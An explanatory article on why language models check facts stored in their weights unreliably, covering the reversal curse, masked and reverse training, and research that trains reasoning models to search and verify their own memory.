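# Self-verification in reasoning traces and why language models check their own stored facts unreliably

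## What does it mean for a model to check a fact against its own memory?

Self-verification, which is common in recent language models, means writing out a claim and then testing it before giving an answer. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train some of these models, called reasoning models, to write at length before they answer, and this preliminary text is called the reasoning trace, chain-of-thought, or thinking. When asked who directed a certain film, a reasoning model may write a name, write "wait", list what it can recall about that person, and then either keep the name or try another. Without a search tool or a document, everything it recalls about the person comes from the same network that produced the name. This is factual self-verification, in which a model checks a factual claim against its own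 stored knowledge. The reliability of such a check depends largely on how models store and retrieve facts.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

A network's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what it outputs. Developers first set them by pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This process also stores a lot of factual information in the weights. Stored knowledge, called parametric knowledge in many papers, is what a model can draw from its weights without a document or search tool. In-context information is text in the model's input, which it can read while answering.

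Ku, Griffiths and Chan, in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*, distinguish learning in the weights from learning in context partly by how long each lasts. Learning in the weights changes the network permanently, whereas learning in context affects its inferences only while the text is in the prompt. For example, a model can look up a number in a telephone directory pasted into the prompt, but once the directory is deleted, the model no longer has the number unless training had already stored it in the weights.

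Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually on a much smaller set of texts. Researchers who study stored knowledge rely on it to teach a model facts they have made up, which appear nowhere on the internet, and then ask the model questions about them. They then know exactly which sentences about those facts the model has seen, which they can rarely know for facts learned in pretraining.

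Training a model on a fact does not guarantee that the model can produce it on request. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that identical training on the same new facts can lead to different retrieval later, depending on which forms of request the model had practised beforehand. So when a model answers a question or checks a fact incorrectly, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be stored there but not retrieved by that particular question or check.

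### Where the checking habit comes from

Much of the checking in reasoning traces grew out of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model produces an output, receives a score, and shifts towards outputs that score well. The most relevant variant is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the score comes from a function that can test the outcome. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives mathematical problem-solving as a typical use. A program compares the final answer with the right one and does not need to judge the reasoning in between.

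The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, in this way. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the reward combined tests of correctness (matching the answer or running the code) and format, and that the model had no human-written reasoning to imitate. Self-verification still appeared during training, including points where the model stopped to reconsider what it had just written. Presumably this happened because rechecking a calculation catches mistakes, and correcting them increases the reward. That does not guarantee that the habit will work equally well on a recalled fact, such as the name of a film director.

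Researchers often detect self-checks by counting words. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that the frequency of "wait", "alternatively" and "but" depends on things that have little to do with the problem. The experiment cut the last 64 tokens from nearly complete traces and had the model generate that stretch again, with or without extra text in the prompt. With a long insertion, 46% of the traces ended within the stretch, compared with 21% without one, and the checking words became rarer. Such counts can show that a model began a check, but they don't measure whether the check was any good.

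Reasoning models also give different answers to the same question on different tries, because they usually draw each token at random from a range of likely ones. A measure called pass@k accounts for this by giving the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For example, a model might have a 20% chance of answering one question correctly on any try and no chance on a second question. Pass@1 is then 10% on average. Over four independent tries, the chance of missing the first question every time is 0.8^4, or about 41%, so the chance of at least one correct answer is 59%. The second question still contributes nothing, so pass@4 averages about 30%. With sixteen tries the average reaches 49%, and it can never exceed 50%. In general, a question with success chance p on each try contributes 1 − (1 − p)^k to the average across questions.

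If a model's pass@k score rises with k, the model can produce the right answers but seldom does so on its first try. But pass@k overstates what a model can do alone, because the scorer uses an answer key to pick out the correct try. Without the key, the model would need a reliable check to pick it out.

### Checks on the page and checks against memory

In the number puzzle CountDown, the player has to combine a handful of given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. If the target is 62, then 68 − 11 + 5 works. A team of researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks used this puzzle to find out how a model detects that it has reached the target. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on CountDown using DeepSeek-R1's training method. Training narrowed the model's style until every trace consisted of an attempt, its result, and then a verdict, either "this works" or "not" followed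 by the target. The researchers therefore always knew which token would contain the verdict.

The researchers found two groups of components involved in verification. In the second half of the network, certain weights promote words such as "success" or "incorrect". Some attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, come before these weights and bring forward the target number from earlier in the text. The researchers then took 300 cases in which the model had found and confirmed a correct solution, and switched off components whenever the model was due to give a verdict. Switching off 33 of the heads, fewer than 6% of the total, almost always stopped the model from confirming its solution. Switching off just three had nearly the same effect. The model would arrive at the right sum, mark it wrong and keep trying. Interfering with the weights that promote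 verdict words had less effect, leaving the model about equally likely to give either verdict.

The team could also make the model accept a wrong answer. In one example, the target was 46 and the model had reached 52, but adding an internal signal that normally accompanies a solved puzzle made it report success. The team demonstrated this on a few puzzles and gave no success rate. In a larger and more general reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1, switching off heads usually disrupted verification only briefly. The model rejected a correct solution, wrote "wait", and then corrected itself. The researchers therefore claim only to have found parts that verification needs, not the whole mechanism.

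All of this concerns a context-based check, in which the model compares a result in its trace with a target in the prompt. The model needs its weights to do the arithmetic, but every fact it needs is in the context.

Now suppose the claim is that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The text contains the claim but not the evidence that would settle it, so the model has to retrieve something from memory to compare it with. This makes it a memory-based check. The CountDown researchers drew the same distinction. They wrote that many tasks probably require verification from general knowledge, which they had not studied, and that similar internal structures might be used there too, though it was less obvious where to look. Their unusually precise account of self-verification therefore covers the case where the evidence is in the text, and it is weak support for any claim about checking facts.

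A prompt in *Task Matters* (2025) shows a memory-based check in its simplest form. It tells the model that it has rich knowledge, gives it a question and an answer, and asks whether the answer is correct, without supplying a document. *LUMOS* (2026) sorts such judgements into four outcomes, because a model can accept or reject either a right answer or a wrong one. Accepting a wrong answer is a false acceptance, and an accuracy figure alone can hide these errors. If 80 out of 100 proposed answers are right, a model that approves everything scores 80% but catches no errors. *LUMOS* therefore reports precision and recall alongside accuracy. When its models reason first, they also see that reasoning while they judge the answer, much as a model does when it checks itself mid-trace, so the context for the check includes any mistake in the reasoning that led to the answer.

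### Reversed and deductive questions

Some questions require a model to do more with its stored knowledge than others. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, in which Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained a model to reason about planted facts and check its own guesses, gives an example. Suppose the training text contains the sentences "dogs are a type of mammal" and "mammals are warm-blooded". If asked what type of animal a dog is, the model only has to repeat the first sentence.

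A reversed question asks for the first entity in a fact the model learned. If the model learned that dogs are mammals, the reversed question is "which animals are mammals?", with dogs as the answer. A deductive question asks for something that follows from several trained facts together. For example, if dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, it follows by a syllogism that dogs are warm-blooded. Latent generalization means correctly answering such questions, whose answers follow from the training text but don't appear in it.

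Some reversed questions are harder than others. If the training text also contains "mammals include canines" and "canines include dogs", a model can reach dogs by chaining those two facts, without reversing the original sentence. Chaudhry and colleagues call this a non-strict reversal. In a strict reversal, no such chain exists, so the model can reach the answer only by reversing the one sentence that states it.

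It also matters whether the premises are in the prompt or in the model's memory. The talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* describes two versions of the same deduction. In one, "A" and "A implies B" are both in the prompt, and the model only has to combine them. In the other, they are separate training documents and the prompt contains only the question of whether B is true, so the model must retrieve both premises from memory without writing out any reasoning.

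### The same facts, read or remembered

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, measured the effect of this difference. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, on a set of texts or put the same texts (for the largest sets, an eighth of them) into its prompt. Facts such as "mammals include dogs" already appear in pretraining data, so most of the tests use nonsense words, replacing dogs with "gruds" and mammals with "abmes", and one uses fictional celebrities. The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to several possible answers and counted the most likely one as its choice, rather than asking it to write an answer.

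| Test | Training material | What the model had to choose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional celebrities | 3,600 examples; for the tested people, the name always came before the description | The right name for a description, out of four | Fine-tuning near zero; in context nearly perfect |
| Nonsense comparisons | 100 comparisons, each in 10 examples | The correct reversal or its opposite | In context better, by a smaller margin |
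| Nonsense syllogisms | 69 pairs of premises | The valid conclusion, out of six statements | Fine-tuning above chance; in context much better |
| Nonsense taxonomy | 2,200 short articles covering 110 categories | Reversals, syllogisms, and inferences about categories with a single trained fact | In context moderately better; hardly any better for single-fact categories |

The celebrity result is the starkest, but it is slightly misleading. With four names to choose from, blind guessing would score about 25%, so a score near zero means that something was pushing the model away from the right name. Lampinen and colleagues explain that fine-tuning had taught the model to produce certain other names after a description, so it tended to choose those names whatever the description was. The test therefore measures both an inability to reverse the fact and a learned bias towards the wrong names.

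The failures were milder on the taxonomy. Fine-tuning alone beat chance on reversals there, probably because related facts provided a second link between the terms. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" may also have learned "eagles have wings", which gives it another link between eagles and birds. Fine-tuning also beat chance on deduction, though Lampinen and colleagues suspect that some of this was word association. A model trained on "all X include Y" and "all Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "all X include Z" without using logic.

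Models can also fail when the facts are in the prompt. Performance in context fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the texts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them.

As a remedy, Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training texts in context and write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. This augmentation brought the celebrity score close to the in-context score, and on the taxonomy it often did better than in-context reading. Weights can evidently store a reversed fact when the training data states it, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't add the reversed version.

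Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024 and wrote no reasoning in these tests, but later studies still found the gap. *New News* (2025) measured it in models of several sizes. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) tracked it during training. After a few passes through the data, models could recite new facts almost perfectly, but their accuracy on questions that required chaining those facts stayed at or below 61%. Larger models still showed the gap, and adding more facts tended to widen it.

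These experiments leave out the reasoning trace, where a model can write down what it remembers and then read it. Once a model has written "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", both sentences are in its context, and it should conclude that dogs are warm-blooded about as easily as if a user had pasted them in. Chaudhry and colleagues built their training on that idea. It suits deductive questions well. A strict reversal is more awkward, because the sentence the model needs to write down begins with the name it is looking for. The model will also read a misremembered sentence in its trace as readily as a true one.

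## Why can a model that knows a fact fail when the question is reversed?

A model can answer a question almost perfectly when it follows the order in which the model learned the fact, and still score zero when the question reverses that order. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure and measured it with invented celebrities. GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington" and "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 celebrities, every training sentence put the name before the description, and for another 30 the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and asked it about each celebrity in both orders.

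| What came first in training | Accuracy in the trained order | Accuracy in the reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50% is low partly because it is harder to reproduce a whole description exactly than a name.)

A model that scores zero may still have learned something, because the correct name could have become more likely without becoming its top choice. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set, and found no detectable difference in four sizes of GPT-3. Using a larger dataset, other training settings, or a different family of models didn't help, nor did adding celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders. But models could reverse a fact that was in the prompt, as in the later tests by Lampinen and colleagues.

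The researchers looked for the same pattern in real facts. GPT-4 could name a parent of a famous person 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it could identify the famous child only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name him as her son. This is weaker evidence than the test with invented celebrities, because the researchers could not see how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may also have learned to avoid questions about private individuals, although older models without that training showed a similar gap. These scores are out of date, but studies from 2026 still find the fine-tuning failure in newer models.

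### One sentence trains one direction

A model might train on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". It reads from left to right, and training raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it. The name is already in context when the model predicts the description, so training makes the description more likely given the name. The model also has to predict the name, but it does so before it has seen the description. As a result, no step trains the model to predict the name from the description, which is what the reversed question requires.

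Berglund and colleagues call this kind of update myopic because it is computed only to improve the current prediction. It doesn't also add information about Daphne Barrington to the model's representation of the film, although that would make sense.

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves this intuition for very simple models. Such a model can be pictured as a table of weights, W, with a row for each token the model might have just read and a column for each token that might come next. The probability of y after x is exp(W[x, y]) divided by the sum of the exponentials across row x. Training on "Tom is the parent of John" increases W[Tom, John] and slightly lowers the rest of Tom's row. The reversed question depends on W[John, Tom], which is in John's row, so this training doesn't change it. If the vocabulary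 has 800 tokens and every weight starts at zero, the model gives Tom a 1 in 800 chance after John, however long it trains on the original sentence.

The proof covers one-layer networks under certain assumptions, so the team also trained networks with 24 layers. The training data included 140 pairs of entities in both orders, which should have taught the networks that the relation was reversible, and another 60 pairs in only one order. The networks learned the training sentences nearly perfectly but did no better than random guessing on the 60 reversals. The weights for the missing direction stayed close to zero.

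Zhu and colleagues point out a problem with training both directions at once. If the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) treated the two orders alike, a model trained on "John is tall" would also learn to write "tall is John".

The analysis also explains why reasoning traces work well for deductive questions. Training a model on "A leads to B" and, separately, on "B leads to C" does not make it more likely to produce C directly after A, but if the model writes down B first, it can reach C through two steps it was trained on.

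### Training the missing direction

One remedy, which Lampinen and colleagues also used, is to add the missing direction to the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They also explain that more text alone doesn't solve the problem because most facts appear rarely, so even a model trained on the whole internet will have seen many facts in only one order.

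Other researchers changed the training objective, meaning what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where the left-to-right model Llama scored 0%. A fine-tuning method that let Llama use context from both sides raised its score by about 70 percentage points.

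Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, investigated which part of such training does the work. They compared three objectives:

- **Next-token prediction** is the ordinary left-to-right method.
- **Masked language modelling** hides some tokens and has the model fill them in from the text on both sides.
- **Masked fine-tuning** keeps the left-to-right order but puts a copy of the sentence with blanks in front of the complete sentence. If the name is blank in the copy, the model has to work it out from the description before it writes the full sentence.

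Some training facts appeared in both orders, to show that the relations were reversible, but the test facts appeared only in the original order. In the table, the "source" is the entity that comes first in that order, such as the celebrity's name.

| Dataset | Next-token prediction | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Masking that never hides the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial three-token facts | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
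| Nonsense comparisons | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

On the nonsense and celebrity datasets, the gap between the two masking methods is hard to interpret because each method used a different model. Masked language modelling used BERT-Large (340 million parameters), and masked fine-tuning used Gemma 3 (4 billion).

The last column shows what happened when the training never hid the source. The model read the name beside the description in every example but never had to produce the name, and reversal accuracy fell to 0%. So context from both sides is not enough by itself, and the model has to practise predicting the source. Even that practice isn't always enough, because on the artificial facts, masked language modelling worked reliably only when the training hid both the source and the other entity at different times.

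A model can also fail when the question keeps the fact's original order. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model on facts of the form "A > B" but never hid B, so the model never had to predict it. When they asked it to complete "A > ...", it scored 0%, even though it had seen that exact sequence throughout training. They call this a prediction bias and note that developers often fine-tune chat models only on the answers in their training examples, so the models may be poor at producing facts that appeared only in the questions.

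### One fact or two entries

Masking enables models to answer reversed questions. It might do this by leading the model either to form a single representation of the fact that it can use in both directions or to store a separate entry for each direction.

Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the model's internal activity just before it answered. This activity is a long list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space, so the angle between two lists shows how similar they are. If the model had a single representation for a fact and its reverse, the two directions should have been close together, but they were far apart under both masking methods.

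Two distant representations might still be connected in a regular way. In some language models, the step from "man" to "king" resembles the step from "woman" to "queen", and there could be a standard step from any fact to its reverse. To look for one, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the step between a fact and its reverse from the step between two different facts. After masked fine-tuning, the classifier could not distinguish reversals from steps to unrelated facts. After masked language modelling, it mainly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same source.

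Both results are consistent with separate storage, but the classifier could detect only linear patterns, and Coda-Forno and colleagues say a nonlinear connection remains possible. They also ruled out the simpler explanation that the models had only learned which names go together. After learning "femp are more dangerous than glon", a model did not answer "femp" when asked to complete "glon are more dangerous than ...". It had learned which was more dangerous, and the researchers concede that this could count as real generalization, however the model stores the facts.

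*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) appears at first to support a single shared representation. Masked diffusion models, which write by filling in blanks in any order, suffer less from the reversal curse. Training on "___ is B" helps them with "B is ___", where the missing answer is also A but the blank is on the other side. In a one-layer model, B's contribution to the score for A is α × Y, where α is the attention that the blank gives to B and Y is the strength of the stored association from B to A. Moving the blank changes α but not Y, so both sentences draw on the same stored association.

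But the sharing is between two positions of the blank, not between the two directions of the fact. The association from A to B is a separate number that needs its own training. In the earlier table, masking trains both W[Tom, John] and W[John, Tom], while next-token prediction on one sentence trains only W[Tom, John]. Jeon and colleagues' account is therefore compatible with the fact having two entries, one for each direction. Their proofs cover only one layer, although they found signs of the same mechanism in two large diffusion models.

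### Meaning, word order and names

A model might also fail because it hasn't learned that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated this possibility from the effect of word order in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. Suppose a model has learned "Tom is the father of John". The question "Who is the son of Tom?" requires the inverse relation but still goes from Tom to John. "Who is the father of John?" keeps the word "father" but goes from John to Tom.

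Researchers trained small models from scratch on invented families. With suitable amounts of data, the models scored above 95% on questions of the "son of Tom" kind, but they did far worse when the order of the names changed. Accuracy dropped similarly for symmetric relations such as friendship, even though these have no inverse to learn. The gap almost disappeared for facts about people's jobs, which appeared in both orders during training. In these models, then, the failure came from word order rather than the meaning of the relation. The training sentences came from templates, and the researchers did not repeat the word-order comparison on a model with ordinary pretraining.

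A left-to-right model can sometimes answer in reverse without having seen the fact in reverse, although the results above suggest otherwise. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples. For a couple such as Alice and Bob, the training data stated that the name of Alice's husband is Bob, that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice, and that the name of Bob is Bob. The last two are identity statements, which add no information about who is married to whom, and no training example went from Bob to Alice. The model answered about 50% of questions like "The wife of Bob is?" correctly, compared with about 0% after training on the marriages alone.

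The explanation again involves a table of weights. For one couple, a simplified version has four cells. Ordinary training fills the cell from Alice to Bob, and the identity statements fill the cells from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. In the one-layer model, training favours the simplest table that fits the data. Once those three cells are filled, the simplest table also has the fourth filled, from Bob to Alice, because the rows for Alice and Bob are then identical. The relation word determines which of the two names the model gives.

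The method is fragile. The more obvious statement "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work, and the best results required repeating the marriage facts six times. Models also learned to copy the name in the question, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each "name" was a one-token number, but 10% when names were three tokens long.

The effect of name length fits a different theory. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that models fail to bind the different appearances of an entity into one concept. When the researchers gave every entity its own symbol, used in both input and output, standard models learned to reverse facts without special training. The models scored 0.81 to 0.98 on a measure that gives 1 when the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 when it always ranks second. When the researchers replaced the symbols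 with two-token names, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

Wang and Sun suggest two reasons. One is inconsistency: a model may represent Mary Stone differently when it reads her name and when it is about to write it, so what it learns about one doesn't reach the other. The other is entanglement. If two names activate overlapping sets of neurons, learning about one person also disturbs the model's representation of the other. For entities a and b, the change to a in one training step is

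Δa = −η(‖α‖² gₐ + (α · β) g_b),

where η is the step size, α and β are the patterns of neurons that the two names activate, and gₐ and g_b are the gradients, which give the correction each representation needs. If the patterns don't overlap, α · β is zero and the correction for b has no effect on a. With more overlap, more of b's correction ends up in a.

A model that predicted concepts instead of tokens could learn reversals, and adding memory layers that kept the names separate improved its performance further. But the researchers had to give the model each concept's position in the text, which ordinary training doesn't do.

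On all of these explanations, a left-to-right model that learns facts with ordinary names in one order doesn't acquire the reverse, even when it understands the relation. The binding theory also roughly predicts the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues found.

These findings conflict on whether next-token prediction makes the failure unavoidable. The 2024 proof by Zhu and colleagues suggests that it does, at least in their simple models, but the experiments with identity statements and with Wang and Sun's symbols show that left-to-right models can sometimes learn reversals they never saw. The 24-layer models used single-token entities, as Wang and Sun's did, and still failed. They had only 140 pairs to learn from, compared with at least 2,500 entities in Wang and Sun's experiment. This may explain the difference, but no one has tested it directly. The successes so far involve small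 models and either unusual names or carefully designed data. For facts a model picks up in ordinary training, the order in which the text states them is still the best guide to which questions it can answer.

### Writing out the steps

A model that can't reverse a fact in one step might be able to do it by reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that reasoning works for some uses of stored knowledge but not for reversal, which they call inverse search. They trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work.

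For some questions, models were far more accurate when they first wrote down the relevant fact. The researchers gave each subject a "luckiness" score and asked which of two people had studied the luckier one. After practice on 50,000 people, models that answered directly were right 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing, while those that first wrote down the two subjects were right 99.6% of the time.

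In inverse search, by contrast, models given all six details about a person almost never produced even the first name. Allen-Zhu and Li report virtually 0% accuracy whatever the prompt. Models still failed after practising on half of the people and after reading several versions of each biography. Using larger models and up to 50 times as much data did not help either. Accuracy rose only when the training biographies put some of the details before the name. Allen-Zhu and Li saw the same asymmetry in GPT-4, which could give the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time but the previous sentence only 0.8% of the time.

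They found one exception, which was that GPT-4 could give the Bible verse before a quoted one by writing down the quoted verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number. Text on the internet puts verse numbers both before and after the verses, so the model had learned to go from a verse to its number and from a number to its verse. The task is therefore a non-strict reversal, whereas the invented biographies offered no chain from the details back to the name. Chaudhry and colleagues tried reinforcement learning that rewarded a model for searching its own memory, which none of these models had been through.

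## Does training a model to reason and check itself improve deductive and reversed answers?

Training a model to reason and check itself can greatly improve its deductive answers, but it helps less with strict reversals. Chaudhry and colleagues trained Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Flash to search its memory in writing before answering. On syllogisms, the trained model did almost as well as a model given the facts in its prompt. On strict reversals, it did better than a model with ordinary fine-tuning but much worse than one given the facts in its prompt.

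### Three stages of training

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on documents about invented things, which put the facts into its weights. They added some question-and-answer pairs to teach the model the answer format. They also put a short task description before each document, partly so that fine-tuning would do less damage to the model's reasoning.

Next, the model learned to imitate reasoning traces from a teacher model, whose prompt contained the relevant facts and sometimes the correct answers. This stage was very small, with 10 prompts for one set of facts and fewer than five people for another. It presumably gave the model a habit that the last stage could strengthen, because reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that a model already shows sometimes.

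In the last stage, the model wrote its own traces, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct answers. A trace with a false memory or a careless check could therefore receive the same reward as a careful one if it reached the right answer.

Two studies of real facts suggest that reinforcement learning matters more than imitation. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to imitate its own traces that had led to correct answers. This raised its score on a set of trivia questions from 60.1% to 63.8%. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point raised it to 70.0%.

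Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, tried to find out which part of reinforcement learning produces such gains. They trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, on obscure facts that it got wrong. They then tested it on well-known facts that involved different relations. It had also got all of these wrong before training, so it started at 0%.

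| Training method | Score on the test facts |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the correct answers | 0.96% |
| Imitating its own correct attempts, collected once | 2.40% |
| Imitating its own correct attempts, with new ones for each batch | 9.62% |
| Reinforcement learning on attempts collected once | 3.37% |
| Reinforcement learning on new attempts before each update | 10.1% |

The model improved most when it kept learning from its own new attempts. Reinforcement learning also pushes a model away from its wrong attempts, but that added almost nothing here. Even with the best method, the model could not recall about 90% of the test facts. Some of those facts may never have been in the weights, since Zhang and colleagues could only estimate what the model had seen from how often the two halves of a fact occur together in large text collections.

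### The teacher's script

Chaudhry and colleagues gave the teacher several pages of instructions. They told it to write a monologue that sounds like someone working out the answer, and to use "I recall" or "I remember" without ever mentioning the text it was reading from. Gemini could then imitate the traces unchanged, even though it had no text to read when it answered.

The central rule is that while the teacher's monologue is about one entity, it may use only facts that have that entity as their subject. In the prompt's example, someone thinking about France may recall that France's most famous landmark is the Eiffel Tower, but not that the Eiffel Tower is a landmark in France. The monologue has to be about the tower before it can include the second fact.

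This stops the teacher from quoting the answer directly from its prompt. Suppose the text contains "A did B" and "B is related to C", and the question is who did B. The teacher is not allowed to quote "A did B", because the subject of that sentence is A and the monologue has only mentioned B so far. It can instead recall that B is related to C and continue from there.

The rule suits a left-to-right model, which usually can't reverse what it has learned. Under the rule, each step goes in a direction that the training text also went. If the teacher could quote any sentence, its traces would be full of jumps that Gemini could not make from memory.

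In its monologue, the model first starts from the subject of the question and follows whatever links it finds. If these don't lead to an answer, it picks a broader category, such as "known locations", and goes through the members as guesses. For each guess, it recalls stored facts about that entity and compares them with the question. This generate-and-verify search lets the model attempt a strict reversal, because it only has to go from a name to a description, which is the direction it was trained on.

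The prompt also calls for self-questioning. After stating that Kary Mullis invented the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying DNA), the monologue might include a question about what else connects him to it, then move on to facts about Mullis to answer it. The researchers wanted these questions to arise naturally, not read like a checklist.

The oddest instruction in the prompt is to make mistakes on purpose. Each trace should contain more than one false claim, often stated confidently, followed by a correction. The mistakes should vary, and include wrong names, wrong details, wrong links between entities and hasty conclusions. The prompt also bans "Ah yes!" before a correct guess, because the phrase would appear only before correct guesses and so reveal that they were correct.

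These corrections are less impressive than they look because the teacher has the facts in its prompt. When it writes "wait, that cannot be true", it is checking against the prompt but describing the check as one from memory. Gemini has to make the same correction without those facts in its prompt, and it could easily learn the phrasing of a correction without learning to tell when one is needed.

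Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that had learned to reason purely by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces. In 80% of the 40 wrong responses they read, the model used words such as "wait" but never really gave up its first guess. In the rest, it went back and forth between several answers before choosing a wrong one. On questions about medical codes, this model scored 37.5% when asked for an answer alone, compared with 48.2% for a reasoning model from the same family.

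The 40 responses were all failures, so they can't show how often the model's corrections worked. Gemini's imitation stage was also much smaller, and the reinforcement learning that followed could have taught the model which habits led to correct answers. But the reward didn't measure the corrections directly, so their quality is unknown.

### Two taxonomies and 120 celebrities

The first dataset simplifies the nonsense taxonomy that Lampinen and colleagues built in 2025. It contains 50 copies of a 7-category structure, each with different invented words, for a total of 350 categories. The structure's properties and relations come from the real world.

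They cut the structure down because they had made the test harder. In 2025 the model only had to prefer the right statement to several wrong ones, whereas here it had to produce every valid answer itself. In a large taxonomy, a question such as "which things are abmes?" could have too many answers to collect.

The score for these questions is F1, which combines precision, P (the share of the model's answers that are valid), with recall, R (the share of the valid answers that the model gives):

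F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, if a question has four valid answers and the model gives five, three of them valid, P is 0.6, R is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67. A model can't get a high F1 by listing every answer it can generate, since that lowers P, or by giving only its most confident answer, since that lowers R.

The test questions asked for facts that the documents implied but didn't state. They included syllogisms and both strict and non-strict reversals.

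The researchers also built a second taxonomy to test whether the reasoning would carry over to new facts. It uses different invented words and, for five of the seven categories, a different kind of property, such as an ability instead of an attribute. The model read documents about both taxonomies but practised reasoning only on the first.

The celebrity dataset comes from Berglund and colleagues. Of its 120 invented people, 30 appeared in both orders during training, 60 only with the name before the description, and 30 only with the description first. The researchers used half of the 60 name-first people for practice and the other half for the test. Each test question was a strict reversal that gave the model a description and asked for the name.

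| | First taxonomy | Second taxonomy | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the facts | 7,140 documents | 7,140 documents | 120 people, in several wordings |
| Imitating the teacher | 10 prompts | None | Fewer than 5 people |
| Reinforcement learning | 974 prompts | None | 30 name-first people, plus people whose reversed fact was already in the training data |
| Test | Implied facts | Implied facts | The other 30 name-first people |

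The training data stated some people's facts in reverse to keep the model from reasoning at length about every question. When the model had already learned to go from a description to a name, it was supposed to give the name with little reasoning.

The celebrity training also included 120 examples in which the model had to produce a name picked at random from the full list, with no description. Without these examples, the model might have learned what each person did but never learned to produce the name unprompted, which is the prediction bias that Coda-Forno and colleagues described. They make the test fairer to the thinking model but also a little artificial, because developers don't usually train a model to produce names from a list of everyone it has read about.

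### A fair opponent for thinking

The researchers compared the thinking model with three alternatives: ordinary fine-tuning on the documents, fine-tuning with train-time augmentation, and in-context learning with the facts in the prompt. In train-time augmentation, a model adds rephrasings, reversals and inferences to the training data, much as Lampinen and colleagues had done.

On the taxonomies, the fine-tuned and augmented models also went through reinforcement learning, but they answered directly instead of writing a trace. This precaution matters because reinforcement learning can improve factual answers without any reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three open models for correct answers to factual questions and told them to answer without explanation. They removed test questions about facts that also appeared in the training questions. Accuracy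 still rose by about 27% on average, relative to its starting level. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, went from 30.2% to 46.4% on a set of real Google searches.

The comparison model also went through reinforcement learning, so the researchers can attribute the thinking model's lead on the taxonomies to its reasoning traces with more confidence. If only the thinking model had received this training, much of its lead might have come from the training rather than from thinking.

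Yang and colleagues found that, after training, a model often got as many questions right in one or two tries as it had previously managed in 16 or 32. With 256 tries, the untrained model could usually produce the same facts. So reinforcement learning mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce occasionally. The training made no meaningful difference on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions that the models almost never got right beforehand.

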